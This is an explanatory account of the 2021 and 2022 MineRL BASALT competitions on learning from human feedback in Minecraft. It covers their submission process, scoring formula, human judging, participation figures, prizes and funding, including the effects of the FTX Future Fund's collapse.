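The *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) lists eight earlier NeurIPS contests that Sharada Mohanty, AIcrowd's chief executive, helped organize, including the first MineRL contest. He had also worked at CERN on crowdsourcing computing power for physics simulations. AIcrowd could reuse its system for receiving MineRL Diamond entries, but BASALT also needed a way to show videos to people and collect their choices.

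In 2021, an entry went through these steps, most of which AIcrowd described on its contest page:

1. A team of up to six people registered and downloaded the starter code, the demonstrations and the example agent.
2. The team trained one agent for each task. Training all four could take up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback.
3. The team uploaded its agents and training code, with a list of the software they needed so that AIcrowd could recreate the setup. Tagging a version of the code submitted it.
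4. AIcrowd's system ran the agents in new worlds and posted the videos online. Visitors and other entrants compared them in pairs, which gave the entry a provisional place on the public leaderboard.
5. After the deadline on October 15, paid contractors who were not competing made the comparisons that decided the main prizes.
6. The organizers inspected the leading teams' training code, ran it again and checked that the new agents behaved like the submitted ones.

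The retraining was meant to catch any team that had trained its agent with far more computing power than the rules allowed, then submitted training code that followed the rules. Running that code would have produced a noticeably worse agent than the one submitted. The organizers did not have to disqualify anyone for this in 2021.

They did change how they combined the scores. The original plan was to rescale the scores on each task to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This works badly when all the agents are about equally bad at something. Suppose their raw scores for building a house have a standard deviation of only 0.2, most of it chance. An agent 0.2 above the average would then get a full point, as much as it might get for a real lead on another task. The final formula avoids this:

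task score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is the agent's raw TrueSkill score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation across the entries. The agent in the example now gets 0.2 instead of 1. The change probably mattered in 2021, when the final scores for the house task ranged only from −0.12 to 0.18. The organizers used the same formula in 2022.

### What went wrong in 2021

Shah and colleagues acknowledged that entrants found the submission system difficult, partly because they had to handle four separate tasks, and that some complained that the contest's landing page was confusing.

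The organizers had expected to pay about $100 to evaluate each submission, so they relied on volunteers for the public leaderboard during the contest. Each comparison a volunteer made counted as an entry in a lottery with five $100 prizes. Volunteers still made too few comparisons for a reliable ranking, and the final order was completely different from the one online. This was a serious handicap for entrants, since the leaderboard was one of the few ways to find out whether a change had helped.

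The organizers also ran short of time. They had allowed two weeks for judging and two for checking the winners' code, but they finished only about a week before the contest's session on December 9, even though there were fewer entries than expected and none of the top teams needed people to give feedback during retraining. They recommended allowing at least three months in future.

### What changed in 2022

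The organizers took over judging for the public leaderboard from volunteers. Under AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* for 2022, an organizer watched one recording of an agent on each task and graded it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant no better than random, 2 meant as good as the baseline and 5 meant human level. These grades did not affect the final result. A single recording is weak evidence, since an agent may happen to start next to a cave, but entrants no longer had to wait for volunteers.

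They also added the introductory diamond shovel task. A program scored each agent by its best result in 20 games, so newcomers could learn the submission system without waiting for human judges. Topics on AIcrowd's forum that autumn included evaluations that timed out and an error about a missing file.

The schedule does not seem to have improved. Teams were asked on AIcrowd's forum to select their final submissions on November 3, less than four weeks before NeurIPS opened on November 28. The judging was still unfinished at the contest's session, according to the abstract for NeurIPS's *Competition results and highlights* (2022), which announced only "preliminary" results from the evaluation so far. The organizers may have preferred to give teams more time and publish the final scores later, but the schedule left far less than the three months their predecessors had recommended.

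### How many people took part

Shah and colleagues and Milani and colleagues give different numbers of participants for 2021, and neither group explains how it counted them. The lower number, about 300, might be a rough estimate, or the higher one, 358, might include people who registered but did little else.

Submissions rose from 271 in 2021 to 504 in 2022, and the number of teams rose from 37 to 63. Milani and colleagues attribute part of the rise in submissions to the introductory track, and they suspect that the extra entrants were mostly less experienced.

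The number of serious entries changed much less. The organizers had planned to send the top 50 entries to paid judges in 2021, but only ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. Only about five teams that year used methods that did not build on the baseline. In the final score tables, seven of the ten teams in 2021 and eight of the eleven in 2022 beat the baseline. The 2022 retrospective instead gives the full totals, ten and eleven, as the numbers of teams that "scored higher than baselines".

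MineRL Diamond, which ran alongside BASALT in 2021, had around 450 participants and 1,190 submissions, or about 2.6 submissions per participant, while BASALT had fewer than one per participant. Shah and colleagues attributed BASALT's low rate to the submission system, the leaderboard and the challenge itself, because entrants could not easily measure their progress.

Milani and colleagues also saw growing interest in the MineRL Discord server, although by their own figures messages fell from 7,047 in 2021 to 5,800 in 2022 and new users fell from 955 to 731. Diamond entrants also used the server in 2021, so it is hard to conclude much about BASALT from either year's figures.

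### Who judged the agents

A small group of contractors judged the 2021 entries. Shah and colleagues thank eight people for the comparisons: Prashanth, Sravan, Soumya, Ramesh, Sahil, Ram, Jaswantsinh and Sumit. The judging required thousands of comparisons because about 80% of them ended in a draw between the two agents.

That left a lot of uncertainty in the ranking. TrueSkill estimates the uncertainty in each score, and the typical standard deviation for one agent on one task was around 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks were independent, the standard deviation of a team's average would be up to about 0.35, while first and third place were only 0.12 apart.

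In 2022, the organizers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Workers needed at least 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate above 99%, and they had to pass a short test of Minecraft knowledge. They also had to explain each choice in writing. The organizers read the explanations and threw out 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for reasons such as duplicated or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 valid answers from 65 workers, with no worker giving more than about a tenth of the answers.

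Draws were much less common than in 2021. They made up 28% of the answers for the cave, 31% for the waterfall and 44% for both the animal pen and the house. Across all four tasks, about 1,900 answers favored one player over the other, compared with only about 600 if draws had been as common as in 2021.

Milani and colleagues caution that the fall in draws may have come from switching to Mechanical Turk, so it doesn't necessarily show that the agents had become easier to tell apart. People who have to justify their answers may watch more carefully. The players also changed, since the 2022 comparisons included two expert humans and an agent that acted at random, and a judge would rarely confuse any of them with a typical entry. The written explanations helped the organizers find bad answers, so they are worth copying whatever caused the fall in draws.

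### What the advisors did

The 2021 contest's three advisors were Sergio Guadarrama of Google Brain, Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research and Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley. Critch does not appear in the proposal, so he probably joined later. The five advisors in 2022 were Critch, Fei Fang, Kianté Brantley, Sam Devlin and Oriol Vinyals.

Little is known about what the 2021 advisors did. The organizing committee, not the advisors, awarded that year's $500 prize for creative research. It went to the third-placed team, NotYourRL, partly for a model that predicted which of two clips was better. The team trained the model on automatic labels because it had no time to collect human ones. The model was right more than 80% of the time, but using it as a reward did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of the final entry. Among the smaller prizes, the main judges had a say only in the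 one for the most human-like agent, which went to KAIROS.

In 2022, each advisor read descriptions of the teams' methods, watched videos of the agents and independently awarded one research prize of $1,000. The advisors could also look at the scores. UniTeam and KABasalt received two prizes each, and KAIROS received one.

The BASALT organizers wanted research on human feedback, but a team could win without doing much of it. Stricter rules would have led to more arguments about what counted as cheating. A separate research prize instead let the advisors reward KABasalt and KAIROS for learning from people's comparisons, despite their low scores. The incentive was fairly weak, since first place was worth seven times as much as a research prize.

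### Who paid for the 2021 contest

Shah and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, Microsoft, AI Journal, OpenAI and Google for funding. Only Open Philanthropy's contribution has a published amount. The grantmaker, which has a program on risks from advanced AI, recommended $70,000 for the contest in the hope of getting more researchers interested in learning from human feedback. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the award to July 2021, the month the contest opened. Good Ventures is a foundation that funds grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so it probably supplied the money.

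The grant went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI is a public charity that gives free services and support to university groups working to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Critch founded it in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath had run it since 2020. BERI probably held the money and paid the contest's bills, so the organizers would not have had to do this through several universities and companies.

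The known costs come to much less than $70,000:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | $11,000 for teams, $1,000 for helpers and volunteer judges | $12,000 |
| Computing grants | 26 × $500 | $13,000 |
| Final judging | 10 teams × $100 | $1,000 |
| Total | | $26,000 |

This reconstruction is partial and uses the announced prize amounts. The computing grants went to entrants who said they lacked the equipment to take part, and the organizers approved 26 of the 27 applications. A sponsor may have donated some of the grants as cloud computing credit, in which case the contest did not pay for all of them in cash.

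The judging figure is the least reliable. It comes from an estimate the organizers made before the contest, and even with only 2,000 comparisons, $1,000 would pay just 50 cents for watching two videos and choosing between them. If the estimate was for one agent on one task, the judging would have cost $4,000. The table also leaves out the recording of the demonstrations, the computers for running and retraining agents, and any fee to AIcrowd. These could easily account for the rest of the grant.

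### Who paid for the 2022 contest

The 2022 retrospective lists the FTX Future Fund, Microsoft, Encultured AI and AI Journal as funders. Open Philanthropy, Google and OpenAI are no longer listed. OpenAI had switched from funding the contest to providing materials for the entrants. Milani and colleagues do not mention any connection between Encultured AI and Critch, who was advising the contest at the time.

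The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It distributed much of its 2022 funding through "regrants". By June, it had given more than 100 outside people their own budgets, mostly toward the lower end of a range from $100,000 to a few million dollars (FTX Future Fund, 2022). These regrantors recommended grants, which the fund screened for possible harms and conflicts of interest and usually approved within 72 hours.

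BASALT received its money through a regrant. *ftx grants*, an online copy of the FTX fund's grant list, describes the regrant as being for a NeurIPS contest "applying human feedback in a non-language-model setting", with BERI as the administrator. Every entry is dated July 27, 2022, which is probably when someone copied the list, so the fund had most likely approved the grant by then. The person who recommended it has not been publicly identified.

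With the new sponsors, the prize money grew from $12,000 to $20,000. The top three teams received $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000, the research prizes came to $5,000, and people who helped other entrants shared $1,000.

### The $100,000 award

The organizers offered a further $100,000, the Blue Sky award, for reaching human level on at least three of the four tasks. AIcrowd's announcement defined human level as judges preferring the agent's attempts to human demonstrations at least half the time. If several teams had qualified, they would have split the money equally.

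No team came close. GoUp, the winner, was well behind both human experts on every task:

| Task | GoUp | Lower-scoring expert | Higher-scoring expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 0.31 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| Waterfall | 1.21 | 1.94 | 2.42 |
| Animal pen | 0.28 | 2.46 | 2.52 |
| House | 1.11 | 2.28 | 2.34 |

In TrueSkill, two players with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison, so an agent would have to score as high as a person to meet the 50% standard. Averaged over the four tasks, GoUp's score was about 42% of the way from the baseline to the weaker expert. GoUp did best on the waterfall task, where it was still 0.73 behind. UniTeam beat GoUp on the cave task with a score of 0.56, but was still far from human level.

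The comparison is a little unfair to GoUp, because the award was for matching the human demonstrations, not these two experts. Milani and colleagues do not report how often judges preferred GoUp's attempts to a person's. The gaps are so large that a weaker human opponent would probably not have changed the outcome on three tasks.

### Whether FTX's collapse affected the payments

FTX collapsed in November 2022, during the judging. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the fund's staff resigned on November 10, a week after teams chose their final submissions. The staff wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its promised grants.

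The BASALT organizers could not have paid the winners before FTX failed, because winners had to attend the NeurIPS session to receive their awards. If an agent had reached human level, the organizers would also have owed $100,000 within weeks of the collapse.

There is no sign that anyone went unpaid. Milani and colleagues describe the prizes as awarded in the announced amounts. They also thank the Future Fund for its financial support, which suggests that at least some of its money had arrived and would fit with how quickly the fund approved regrants. But the acknowledgment does not show when the money came or whether the winners received it, and the organizers could have paid $20,000 in prizes from the other three sponsors' money.

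BERI was one of several recipients of FTX money that faced demands to return it, and it later announced the outcome of settlement proceedings under the title "BERI returns all FTX funds". If "all" is literal, BERI returned whatever FTX money it had received for BASALT, including any it had already spent on the contest, so BERI or its other donors ended up paying for part of the 2022 contest.
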